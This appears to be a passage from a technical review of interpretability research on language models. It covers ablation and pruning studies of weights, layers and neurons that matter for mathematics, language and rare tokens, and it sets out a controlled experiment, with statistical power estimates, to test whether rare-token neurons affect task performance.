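A component can be vital for mathematics simply because the model needs it for everything. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, developed a method called MathNeuro to exclude such components. Its units are individual weights, not neurons. It runs the model on sample texts and scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signal it receives:

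$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^k \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight, $X_j^k$ is the $j$-th input to its layer for sample $k$, and $N$ is the number of samples, usually 500. Calculating the scores requires only ordinary runs of the model, without gradients. The researchers calculate them once on mathematics problems, from GSM8K or a harder set called MATH, and again on other text, from either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In each layer, they keep the weights that score in the top few per cent for mathematics but not for the other text.

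The researchers tested the method on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. Setting the weights it selected to zero almost eliminated each model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, while scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as they did when random weights were set to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the selected weights made up only 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the model. Using MATH instead of GSM8K gave similar results.

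Without subtracting the shared weights, the deletion also destroyed performance on RACE and MMLU. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it destroyed GSM8K performance at every proportion tested, starting with the top 0.01 per cent of weights. Some of the weights that matter most for mathematics therefore also matter for other tasks. Rare-token neurons could likewise affect a mathematics score without being specific to mathematics.

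Christ and colleagues also tested the pruned models on tasks they had not used to select the weights. Performance fell on three other mathematics tests but mostly held up on five other tests, including next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. So a model can lose most of its ability to solve mathematics problems and still predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

The test formats leave some doubt about what the models lost. GSM8K requires the model to write out a full solution, while RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an option. A sample GSM8K solution was incoherent after the deletion, so the model may have lost some of its ability to write long answers. However, the researchers report that performance also fell on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. A useful comparison would be to delete the weights that matter for RACE but not for GSM8K. If that harmed reading but not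 mathematics, it would show that mathematics wasn't simply the easier ability to break.

Increasing the selected weights by 10 per cent in the smaller models and 1 per cent in the largest raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4 to 17 per cent. On MATH the relative gain was 5 to 35 per cent. Scores on RACE and MMLU hardly changed. These gains are less certain than the deletion results. The GSM8K test used the same 200 problems every time, so a gain of 3 points is only six more correct answers. The researchers also tried several settings and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate an improvement. Increasing random weights sometimes helped too.

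These results concern individual weights, so it is difficult to tell from them which neurons matter. Each MLP neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 6,144 weights, so MathNeuro could delete about a hundred from every neuron without removing any neuron entirely. Many of the selected weights may also belong to attention heads. Christ and colleagues tried an existing method for finding task-specific neurons by how often they activate, but its results were inconsistent across models.

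They also report that the selected weights were spread fairly evenly through the network and suggest that mathematical ability is too. But the method takes the same proportion of top weights from every layer before subtracting the shared ones, so the fairly even spread is partly a result of the method.

### Removing whole layers

Other evidence suggests some layers matter much more than others. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by setting its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. They tested each model on GSM8K, MATH500, and factual questions from TriviaQA.

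Removing certain layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80 per cent. The critical layers were 15 and 18 in Llama and 23 in Qwen. On TriviaQA no layer stood out in this way, and the largest losses were only 10 to 30 per cent. (Removing one of the first layers is a separate case, because the models could then no longer write coherent text.)

As with last-layer ablations, a longer solution offers more chances for an error, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that mathematics depends on special layers while factual recall doesn't. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 80 per cent. Accuracy then falls by about 19 per cent on a one-step question and by about 65 per cent on a five-step problem, where it drops from 95 to 33 per cent. This could explain much of the difference in the size of the damage between the two tests. It explains less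 well why the damage in mathematics was concentrated in a few layers, unless those layers do something that each step needs.

Layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama may be needed for calculation. In an example from Nepal and colleagues, a model has to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently and planned the right steps, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. These are only two examples, but in both the model kept its method and got the arithmetic wrong.

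In the instruction-tuned Llama model, removing only the MLP from layer 18 did nearly as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing only its attention had little effect. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 addition neurons in the layer 18 MLP, in the same family of 8-billion-parameter models. If both studies number the layers in the same way, those neurons may partly explain why the layer is critical. Ablating the 28 neurons while the model solves GSM8K problems would test this directly.

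Removing a layer can't by itself show which neurons matter for mathematical reasoning, because it disables thousands of them at once. The result would look the same whether the model depended on 28 neurons in that layer or 5,000. A layer that seems unimportant may still contain neurons that matter, if other layers can compensate for its removal. A layer may also seem more important than it is, because removing it disrupts the input to every later layer.

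The layer results give only a rough indication of whether rare-token neurons matter for mathematical reasoning. The most critical layers for mathematics are well before the end of the network, although Nepal and colleagues found that performance dropped somewhat when they removed the final layers of the Llama models. That drop could come from the neurons or the attention heads in those layers.

### What post-training changes

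Nepal and colleagues compared four versions of each model: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and one trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The critical layers were the same in all four versions, even though post-training changed how well the models performed. They also stayed the same across the five difficulty levels of MATH500.

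This suggests that post-training mostly builds on organisation the model acquired during pre-training. It also strengthens the case for studying mathematical components in base models, as Nikankin, Naganna and Baeumel each did with their colleagues. However, neurons within a layer could exchange roles during post-training without changing the layer's importance. To rule that out, researchers would have to identify arithmetic neurons in a base model and ablate the same ones in its post-trained versions.

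Some newer work studies reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) examines how a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions handles mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty and in two answering modes. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature can combine many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many features, so finding a feature for difficult problems wouldn't identify a neuron for them.

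Other work on neurons has practical aims. *NeuReasoner* (2026) proposes a "mixture of neurons" to make reasoning easier to explain and control, and *NEAT* (2026) proposes using neurons to end a model's reasoning early. A neuron whose activity shows that the model has finished could be useful for stopping early even if the solution doesn't depend on that neuron.

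## Does importance measured on ordinary text predict damage to task performance?

The closest evidence on whether a neuron ranking based on web text predicts damage to task performance comes from experiments that score parts of a model on ordinary text, remove some of them, and test the model on tasks.

Most of these experiments aim to shrink the model, so they remove the parts with the lowest importance scores. They can show that a part with a low score on ordinary text matters for a task. Rare-token neurons are among the highest-scoring parts, for which there is less evidence. Most of it comes from a few weights whose removal breaks the whole model.

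### Pruning with web text

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and computation. The usual methods choose the weights with the help of calibration data, typically 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, the same collection that the rare-token studies sampled. For a layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$ from that text, they look for weights $\hat{W}$, many of them zero, that minimise

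$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$$

so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. Wanda, one such method, removes the weights with the lowest product of weight size and input strength, which is essentially the score that MathNeuro applies to mathematics problems. Another, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Neither measures next-token loss directly, so a pruning score is related to the loss change but isn't the same thing.

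Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, produced 1,800 compressed models and tested each on 11 tasks, mostly commonsense reasoning. Removing half the weights of LLaMA 7B with SparseGPT, using C4 as calibration data, lowered its average accuracy from 64.3 to 53.9 per cent. Accuracy also depended on which passages were sampled from C4. Across ten samples, accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 66.4 to 73.0 per cent, although each sample had 262,144 tokens, about ten times as many as Liu and colleagues used to rank neurons. Pruning involves billions of small choices, so a single neuron's rank may be more stable, but the spread is a reason to check whether neuron rankings also change with the sample.

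Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, report both perplexity and task scores for the same settings. They removed half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B using Wanda and C4. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.94 to 8.48, an increase in loss of only 0.20 nats. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 46.9 per cent on RACE, the reading test, and from 38.7 to 27.6 per cent on SVAMP, a set of word problems that need at most two operations. GSM8K was not a useful test here because the intact model solved only 5.8 per cent of its problems.

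Calibrating on a task's own data didn't reliably preserve the pruned model's accuracy on that task. The model scored 28.3 per cent on SVAMP when calibrated on SVAMP questions and answers, 28.8 per cent with the Pile, a general pre-training collection, and 30.7 per cent with worked solutions from GSM8K. These differences are small enough to be chance. The calibration text did have to be meaningful, however. Average accuracy over nine tasks was 38.2 per cent with the Pile and 22.4 per cent with text containing only ellipses.

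### Reasoning models

The choice of calibration text matters much more for models that write long solutions. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, pruned Qwen models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They used SparseGPT with a million calibration tokens and tested the models on MATH500. The pruned models below all had half their weights removed.

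| Calibration text | 1.5-billion model, accuracy (%) | 7-billion model, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 83.2 | 93.6 |
| C4 | 35.6 | 74.4 |
| Mathematics problems without solutions | 49.6 | 81.2 |
| The same problems with the model's own reasoning | 66.4 | 90.0 |

SparseGPT removed the same number of weights each time, so the gap must come from which weights it removed and how it adjusted the others. Calibration on web text evidently underestimates the importance of some weights that the model needs for mathematics. Calibrating the 7-billion-parameter model on C4 also made its solutions much longer and less accurate, increasing the time needed for the whole test from 23 to 135 minutes.

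In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the damage depends on how hard the task is. They pruned the same 7-billion-parameter model to the same degree. When they calibrated with the best of three general text collections, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 3.3 points, to 89.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by more than 10 points on each of the harder benchmarks. Someone who tested only GSM8K might have concluded that web text was good enough for calibration.

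Calibrating on human-written worked solutions raised scores on the harder mathematics tests by 7.1 to 8.4 points compared with general text. But it lowered accuracy by another 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, leaving the model at about 24 per cent, no better than guessing. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning gave 35.1 per cent. Reasoning that reached a wrong answer worked almost as well as reasoning that reached the right one, averaging 40.6 per cent compared with 41.3 per cent over three hard benchmarks. So the calibration text apparently needs to resemble the model's own reasoning, and whether its mathematics is correct matters less.

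An importance ranking may also become inaccurate once some units have been removed. A different paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), removes whole units from a reasoning model in stages. When pruning increased from 30 to 40 per cent with the old calibration texts, accuracy on GSM8K was 65.1 per cent. Replacing 40 per cent of those texts with newly generated reasoning raised it to 75.3 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who ranks neurons one at a time in an intact model and then ablates them as a group.

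The test format can also hide some of the damage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) starts from questions that a model answered correctly both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. After pruning, the model often could no longer write the answer under greedy decoding but still chose it from the list. Some of those choices must be lucky guesses, but a multiple-choice benchmark could still miss damage that would be obvious in the model's written answers.

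### Language-specific neurons

Pruning removes weights from all over a model. Studies of languages come closer to the rare-token work, because they pick out particular MLP neurons using ordinary text. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, identified such neurons from Wikipedia articles in several languages, in Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. For each neuron they calculated how often it was active in each language, rescaled these frequencies so that they summed to one, and took the entropy:

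$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{l} P_l \log P_l$$

Here $P_l$ is the neuron's share of activity in language $l$. A low score means the neuron is active mostly in one or a few languages. This method selects neurons by their activity instead of their effect on the loss. Mondal and colleagues then checked that effect by setting the selected neurons to zero, which significantly raised perplexity in the corresponding language. In Llama 3.1, most of the selected neurons were in roughly the last seven of 32 layers.

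They fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it in other languages with and without the neurons. In XNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage, and the figures below give the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| Model and test | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
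|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, XNLI | 80.5 → 79.8 | 75.0 → 74.4 | 70.0 → 68.5 | not tested |
| Mistral Nemo, XNLI | 80.5 → 79.2 | 76.1 → 74.9 | 66.8 → 66.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, XQuAD | 41 → 32 | 38 → 23 | not tested | 56 → 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, XQuAD | 39 → 13 | 38 → 22 | not tested | 47 → 14 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity but doesn't significantly degrade task performance. That is right for XNLI, but on XQuAD zeroing these neurons clearly hurt performance. The conclusion does hold for XQuAD when neurons are selected by their 90th-percentile activation, a second method that picked largely different neurons. The two tests probably differ because XNLI requires only one of three labels, while XQuAD requires the exact words in the target language. If so, neurons that help predict a language matter much more when the task requires the model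 to produce that language than when it only requires a judgement.

They also replaced the neurons' activations with averages from Wikipedia text in the target language, which is close to the ablation in the rare-token studies. In Mistral Nemo, this cut the exact-match score for Chinese from 47 to 24, but a looser score that gives credit for partly correct answers hardly changed (74.9 and 74.0). The model apparently still found roughly the right words but got the details wrong.

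None of this improved the models much. The best adjustments on XNLI typically gained less than a point, and fine-tuning the language-specific neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a related group of neurons as essential for reasoning. These neurons move a model's internal state between a space for one language and a space shared by all languages, but many of them aren't specific to a language. The two papers select different neurons, so their results don't contradict each other.

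### Removing what ordinary text hardly uses

The most informative study removes directions in the weights instead of neurons. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop a model from reciting memorised text. They worked with curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. From about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, they estimated the curvature of each MLP weight matrix and rewrote the matrix as a sum of components:

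$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a typical pattern in the matrix's inputs, with strength $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is a typical pattern in the gradients at its output, with strength $\lambda_i$. A component has high curvature if ordinary text often excites it and the loss is sensitive to the result. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B.

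The selection ranks directions by how much ordinary next-token prediction depends on them and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The usual second-order estimate of how much the loss rises when a component is removed is $\tfrac{1}{2}C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$. The selection omits the factor $C_{ij}^2$, so it doesn't quite rank by effect on the loss.

Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, a loss increase of 0.18 nats, and exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. The effect on tasks varied widely.

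| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions answered from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |

The rise in loss is almost the same as in Bandari and colleagues' pruned Llama 2, but the damage is distributed differently. Llama 2 kept 72 per cent of its accuracy on RACE, where the passage is supplied, whereas OLMo-2 lost almost nothing on questions with a supplied text. The models, tests and texts all differ, but this rough comparison suggests that average loss is a poor guide to which abilities have suffered. Williams and Aletras cite a similar finding from earlier research, that compression particularly affects tasks that depend on knowledge.

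Question format can't easily explain the gap between answering from memory and answering from a supplied text, because Merullo and colleagues used TriviaQA questions both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The damage to mathematics seems to be mainly in the arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The most damaged tasks also tended to be those whose activations lined up most strongly with the deleted components. The researchers chose the layers because editing them suppressed recitation, so other layers might give a different pattern.

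Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by as much as 78 per cent on the least frequent relations, such as the head of a company, but changed by a few points on the most frequent, such as a country's largest city. The frequency ordering is approximate because it comes from a related measure in an earlier OLMo model. Rare facts do not necessarily involve rare tokens, but the result raises doubts about any method that ranks parts of a model by an average over ordinary text.

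The difficulty is in the averaging. A direction that the model needs for one fact may have very high curvature on that fact and none on anything else, so it barely registers over 20 million tokens. A direction that every input uses a little adds up to a large total. The same thing happens with the loss change of a neuron, which is a weighted average over all the kinds of prediction in the text:

$$\Delta\text{loss} = \sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k$$

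where $p_k$ is the share of tokens of kind $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the neuron's average effect on them. Suppose calculations make up 0.1 per cent of a text. A neuron that changes the loss by 5 nats on calculations and has no other effect scores 0.005. A neuron that changes the loss by 0.05 nats on every token scores 0.05. The second neuron ranks far above the first, although the first matters a hundred times more for calculation. Restricting the average to rare tokens, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. A calculation whose answer is a common number then drops out of the average altogether.

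### A few weights that break everything

The opposite risk arises at the top of the ranking, where a part of the model can have a very large effect on the loss because the rest of the model depends on it. The extreme case is a super weight, a single number whose removal can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues found these weights by looking for spikes in activation. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in five models. They set the weights to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

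| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

OLMo-7B is an exception. Its loss rose by about 8.4 nats, but its ARC-Easy score fell by only 12.8 points. The RACE score of Bandari and colleagues' pruned model fell by 18.1 points after its loss rose by 0.20 nats. Subramanian and colleagues point out that multiple-choice scoring explains part of this, because a model can predict text very badly and still rank the right option first.

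Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in each of five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all models. They chose those weights by size instead of by activation spikes. One of the five models was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama 3 model that collapsed. The result shows that the largest weights aren't necessarily super weights, but leaves open whether these models have super weights elsewhere.

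Indispensable weights aren't necessarily good ones to train, either. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2 per cent, though the researchers ran this control only once.

Super weights don't seem to be specific to one kind of text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 passages tested. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in experts, which are whole subnetworks. The same few experts stood out on web pages, encyclopedia articles, school mathematics and computer code. Removing them made two reasoning models repeat themselves and lose the ability to reason, while removing three other experts from one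 layer raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) has the method closest to that of the rare-token work. It uses perplexity to locate critical neurons, then checks how disrupting them affects downstream tasks. It argues that grammar, meaning and local prediction depend on one another, so disrupting these neurons can cause failures in all three. If so, perplexity predicts damage to tasks, but a fall in a mathematics score after ablating the neurons wouldn't show that they had anything to do with mathematics.

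In the formula above, a part that everything depends on has a large $\Delta_k$ for every kind of prediction, so it will rank near the top on web text, rare tokens and mathematics problems without being specialised for any of them.

Rare-token neurons probably can't cause a collapse the way super weights do. The nine super-weight positions in OLMo-1B are in layers 1 to 12 of 16, where a disturbance can spread through all the later layers, whereas rare-token neurons are in the last layer. But a last-layer neuron can still have a general effect. For example, ablating an entropy neuron could change the loss substantially on rare tokens, common tokens and the text of mathematics solutions, while rarely changing an answer.

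## What experiment would show whether rare-token neurons matter in practice?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would mean ablating rare-token neurons and then scoring the model on question answering, mathematics or a specialised domain. Liu and colleagues left this to future work, and later studies of task performance selected neurons in other ways. The test would need an open model, a few thousand questions and better controls than most neuron studies have used.

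### The closest design so far

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) tested whether neurons that matter for one medical exam also matter for others. They searched all layers of six medical models for MLP neurons that supported the right answer on MedQA, a set of four-option questions. For each candidate neuron, they gave all its output weights the same magnitude, kept their signs, and measured the change in the margin, the logit of the right option minus the highest logit among the wrong options.

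They then mean-ablated the 38 to 66 neurons selected in each model, and accuracy on MedQA fell by 6 to 28 points. The largest fall, 28.4 points, was in AlphaMed-8B. But the same ablation left that model's accuracy unchanged on MedMCQA, another medical exam, and raised it by 0.8 points on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers. Neurons selected on web text could easily be irrelevant to medicine, since even those selected on one medical exam can be irrelevant to another.

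Shreyas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't mean-ablate random neurons for comparison, so some of the damage on MedQA may be damage that ablating other neurons would also cause. Their results also show why a test should report accuracy as well as margins. In two models, altering the neurons' weights raised the average margin on PubMedQA, but ablating the neurons lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 3.3 points.

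### Choosing a model and finding the plateau

The model has to be good enough at the tasks for an ablation to measurably reduce its performance. Its training text must be public, so that researchers can count tokens and facts, and it should come in base and post-trained versions. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI meet these conditions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report that introduced them, describes the release of the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model performs about as well as Qwen 3 32B, which has no public base version.

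The rare-token studies covered only GPT-2 and Pythia models, so the researchers would first have to check whether Olmo 3 has a plateau. They should do this on two separate samples of web text and keep only the neurons that reach the plateau in both. If the model has no plateau, they could still ablate the top one per cent of neurons, but this would not test the original claim.

Some newer models rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the formula that the rare-token studies used for the ablated final vector doesn't hold exactly in them. The researchers would need to change the activations directly and recompute the steps that follow.

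A smaller pilot could use the Pythia models and the copying task from Bayat Makou and colleagues, where the experimenter chooses the answer token. They took 26,863 tokens that are complete words in unaccented Latin letters and divided them into frequency bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range. They then kept only lower-case words and matched the bands for word length, which left 703 tokens in each of four bands. Ablating the rare-token neurons during this task would show whether the damage depends on the answer's frequency when little else changes. But copying is easy for these models, so a lack of damage wouldn't rule out an effect on harder tasks.

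### Stronger controls

The researchers should choose the set of neurons using web text before they look at any task, then ablate the whole set together. They should also ablate smaller sets, such as the top 10 and the top 20. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that masking part of a critical set had little effect, while masking all of it caused a sudden collapse.

An equal number of randomly chosen neurons is not a sufficient control. When Xu and colleagues zeroed a random one per cent of units in layer 3 of their model, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.8 points. When they chose the one per cent by weight size, it fell by 13.6 points, although this method takes no account of mathematics. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also found that ablating neurons with large weights reduced performance, though it didn't cause the complete collapse seen when the paper's "keystone" neurons were ablated.

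Random controls should therefore disturb the model about as much as the rare-token neurons do. For one neuron, the average squared size of the disturbance from mean ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert(\bar{n}_i-n_i)\,w_i\rVert^2=\mathrm{Var}(n_i)\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2$$

where $w_i$ is its output direction. Matching each control neuron on activation variance and output norm makes the individual disturbances equal. For a group, however, the total is

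$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(n_i,n_j)\;w_i\cdot w_j$$

which is larger if neurons that vary together also push in similar directions.

*Emergent Specialization* studied groups of 50 neurons in Pythia-410M. Neurons that suppress rare tokens had an average activation correlation of 0.052 and an average cosine similarity between weight vectors of 0.133. If those are output weights and the two quantities are unrelated across pairs, the squared disturbance from the group is about $1+49\times0.052\times0.133=1.34$ times that from 50 independent neurons. The same calculation gives 1.02 for the random group. A control group matched only neuron by neuron could therefore cause too little disturbance, so the experiment should also match the total disturbance from each group.

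Three other comparison sets would help to explain any damage:

- The neurons with the largest effect on common tokens would show whether the rare-token neurons are specialists or simply strong. If the two sets are mostly the same, there is little specialisation to test.
- Known entropy neurons would show how much of the effect comes from changes in confidence.
- A set from the same layer that raises the loss on web text by the same amount would show whether the damage depends on which neurons the researchers remove or only on how much worse the model becomes.

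Kong et al. used a loss-matched control of this kind in their study of grammar. They disturbed one per cent of the neurons in each layer, and the control had to disturb about 40 per cent to match the loss. Disturbing the chosen neurons harmed grammar more than the control did but harmed performance on other benchmarks less, so the chosen set wasn't simply more damaging overall. The equivalent result here would be that rare-token neurons matter more for answers with rare tokens and common-token neurons matter more for other answers.

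### Why the ablation needs two averages

A neuron's average activation may not be the same on web text and mathematics. If the replacement value is $m$, the average squared change in activation during the task is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[(n-m)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{task}}(n)+(\bar{n}_{\text{task}}-m)^2$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.2 on web text and 1.2 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on mathematics. Replacing its activation on mathematics with the mathematics average gives a mean squared change of 0.01. Replacing it with the web average gives 1.01, almost all of which comes from moving the neuron to a level that is unusual for mathematics.

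Fixing a neuron at its task average removes its variation from token to token, so any damage would show that the model uses this variation. But this test would miss a neuron that helps by staying at a high level throughout the task. Using the web average instead would reveal such a neuron, although the damage might also come from the unusual value itself. Shifting the control neurons by a similar amount would help separate these explanations. The researchers should calculate the task average from questions outside the test, using only positions where the model is writing its reply, since last-layer neurons can't affect the answer anywhere else.

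Setting activations to zero isn't a neutral alternative to mean ablation for neurons whose average activation is far from zero. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods in models trained to score other models' answers, and used zero ablation for the rest of its experiments because mean ablation gave more variable results. For rare-token neurons, using the average activation on web text keeps the experiment comparable with the original studies, and using the average on task text checks whether the choice of text explains the result.

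### The questions

A question-answering experiment needs separate measures of token rarity and fact rarity. Researchers could measure token rarity by counting how often the answer's least common token appears in Olmo 3's training text, and fact rarity by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. *RPDR* (2026) more simply defines a question as rare if its subject appears fewer than a set number of times, but this ignores how often the subject and answer appear together.

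The questions can be sorted into four groups by whether the answer contains a rare token and whether the fact is obscure. If the neurons help the model write rare tokens, ablating them should do the most harm when the answer contains one, whether the fact is obscure or well known. If they help with obscure knowledge, ablation should harm answers about obscure facts even when the answer is a common word such as "red". Existing tests may contain few answers with rare tokens, so the researchers might have to start from a list of such tokens and write questions for them.

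The model should write its answers instead of choosing option letters. For medical questions, the researchers could remove the options from MedQA and ask for the name of the disease or drug. They should also run the original multiple-choice version. If accuracy drops only in the written version, that would suggest that the neurons affect the model's ability to produce the term rather than its ability to recognise the answer.

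For mathematics, GSM8K is useful because many other studies have used it, but a strong post-trained model may solve nearly all of it. The full MATH test set has harder problems, and enough of them to detect small effects. A single year's AIME, a competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

If the neurons are in the last layer, the researchers don't have to generate every long solution again. Under greedy decoding, they can take the intact model's solution and recompute only the last MLP block and the output at each position. They need to generate new text only if the most probable token changes, starting from the first position where it does. This saves enough computation to make testing a hundred control sets practical, instead of just one. It also shows whether the solutions diverge at rare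 words, at numbers or at connecting words such as "since".

The researchers should then test every set of neurons on every task, as Han and colleagues did with their 46 tasks. Otherwise, a drop in mathematics performance could look specific to mathematics only because nobody had checked for the same drop on other tasks.

### How many questions are enough?

The test compares two versions of the model on the same questions, one with the rare-token neurons ablated and the other with a control set of neurons ablated. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show which version is better. Let $\psi$ be the share of such questions and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy. The difference in score on each question is 1, 0 or −1, with mean $\delta$ and variance $\psi-\delta^2$.

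To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of questions must be about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the model gets 4 per cent of questions wrong only when the rare-token neurons are ablated, and 2 per cent wrong only when the control set is ablated. Accuracy is then 2 points lower with the rare-token neurons ablated, and the two conditions differ in correctness on 6 per cent of questions. Detecting that drop takes about 1,170 questions. Detecting a 1-point drop when the conditions differ on 5 per cent of questions takes about 3,900, almost three times as many as the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

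The next table gives the smallest drop that several test sets could detect with the same reliability if 5 per cent of answers differ.

| Test set | Questions | Smallest detectable drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 |
| Full MATH test set | 5,000 | 0.9 |
| PopQA | about 14,000 | 0.5 |

These figures assume a single comparison over the whole test set. Showing that ablation harms rare answers more than common ones takes more questions, because it means comparing two drops in accuracy. If ablation lowers accuracy by 2 points for rare answers and not at all for common ones, and changes 6 per cent of answers in each group, the researchers would need about 2,350 questions per group. Finding a significant drop for rare answers but not for common ones doesn't by itself show that the two drops differ.

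A null result should also be reported with a confidence interval. If accuracy on GSM8K is the same in both conditions and 5 per cent of answers differ, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy is 1.2 points either way. With 3,900 questions, it would be about 0.7 points either way.

Random sampling of tokens would add noise. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 20 per cent of the problems, and always or never solves the others. Two runs of the same intact model would then disagree on about 10 per cent of the problems. Greedy decoding avoids most of this noise, so the main test should use it. But entropy neurons may affect accuracy mainly under sampling, so the researchers should add a second test with many sampled answers per question.

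### How to read the results

Each result below means a difference from the matched controls, with either average as the replacement value.

| Result | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only where answers contain rare tokens | The role in next-token prediction carries over, but only to writing rare tokens | Whether the harm is the same for obscure and well-known facts |
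| Equal harm on all tasks and answers | The neurons have a general role and aren't specialists | Whether the top common-token neurons do as much harm |
| Loss changes but accuracy doesn't | The neurons mainly adjust probabilities without changing the top token | Whether entropy neurons have the same effect, and whether sampled answers change |
| Harm in mathematical solutions with few rare tokens | The neurons have another role, perhaps at uncertain steps | Which tokens change first, and whether they had low probability |

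The last result would be the most surprising. It would fit the suggestion that some of these neurons respond to uncertainty rather than rarity. Researchers could test this by matching tokens for probability.

Ablation could also harm the base model but not the post-trained one. In that case, later training may have moved the neurons' role to other neurons or made the top tokens harder to displace. Researchers could rank the neurons again in the post-trained model and repeat the test. If ablating the new set causes harm and ablating the old one doesn't, the role has moved.

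### What the results would mean for practical uses

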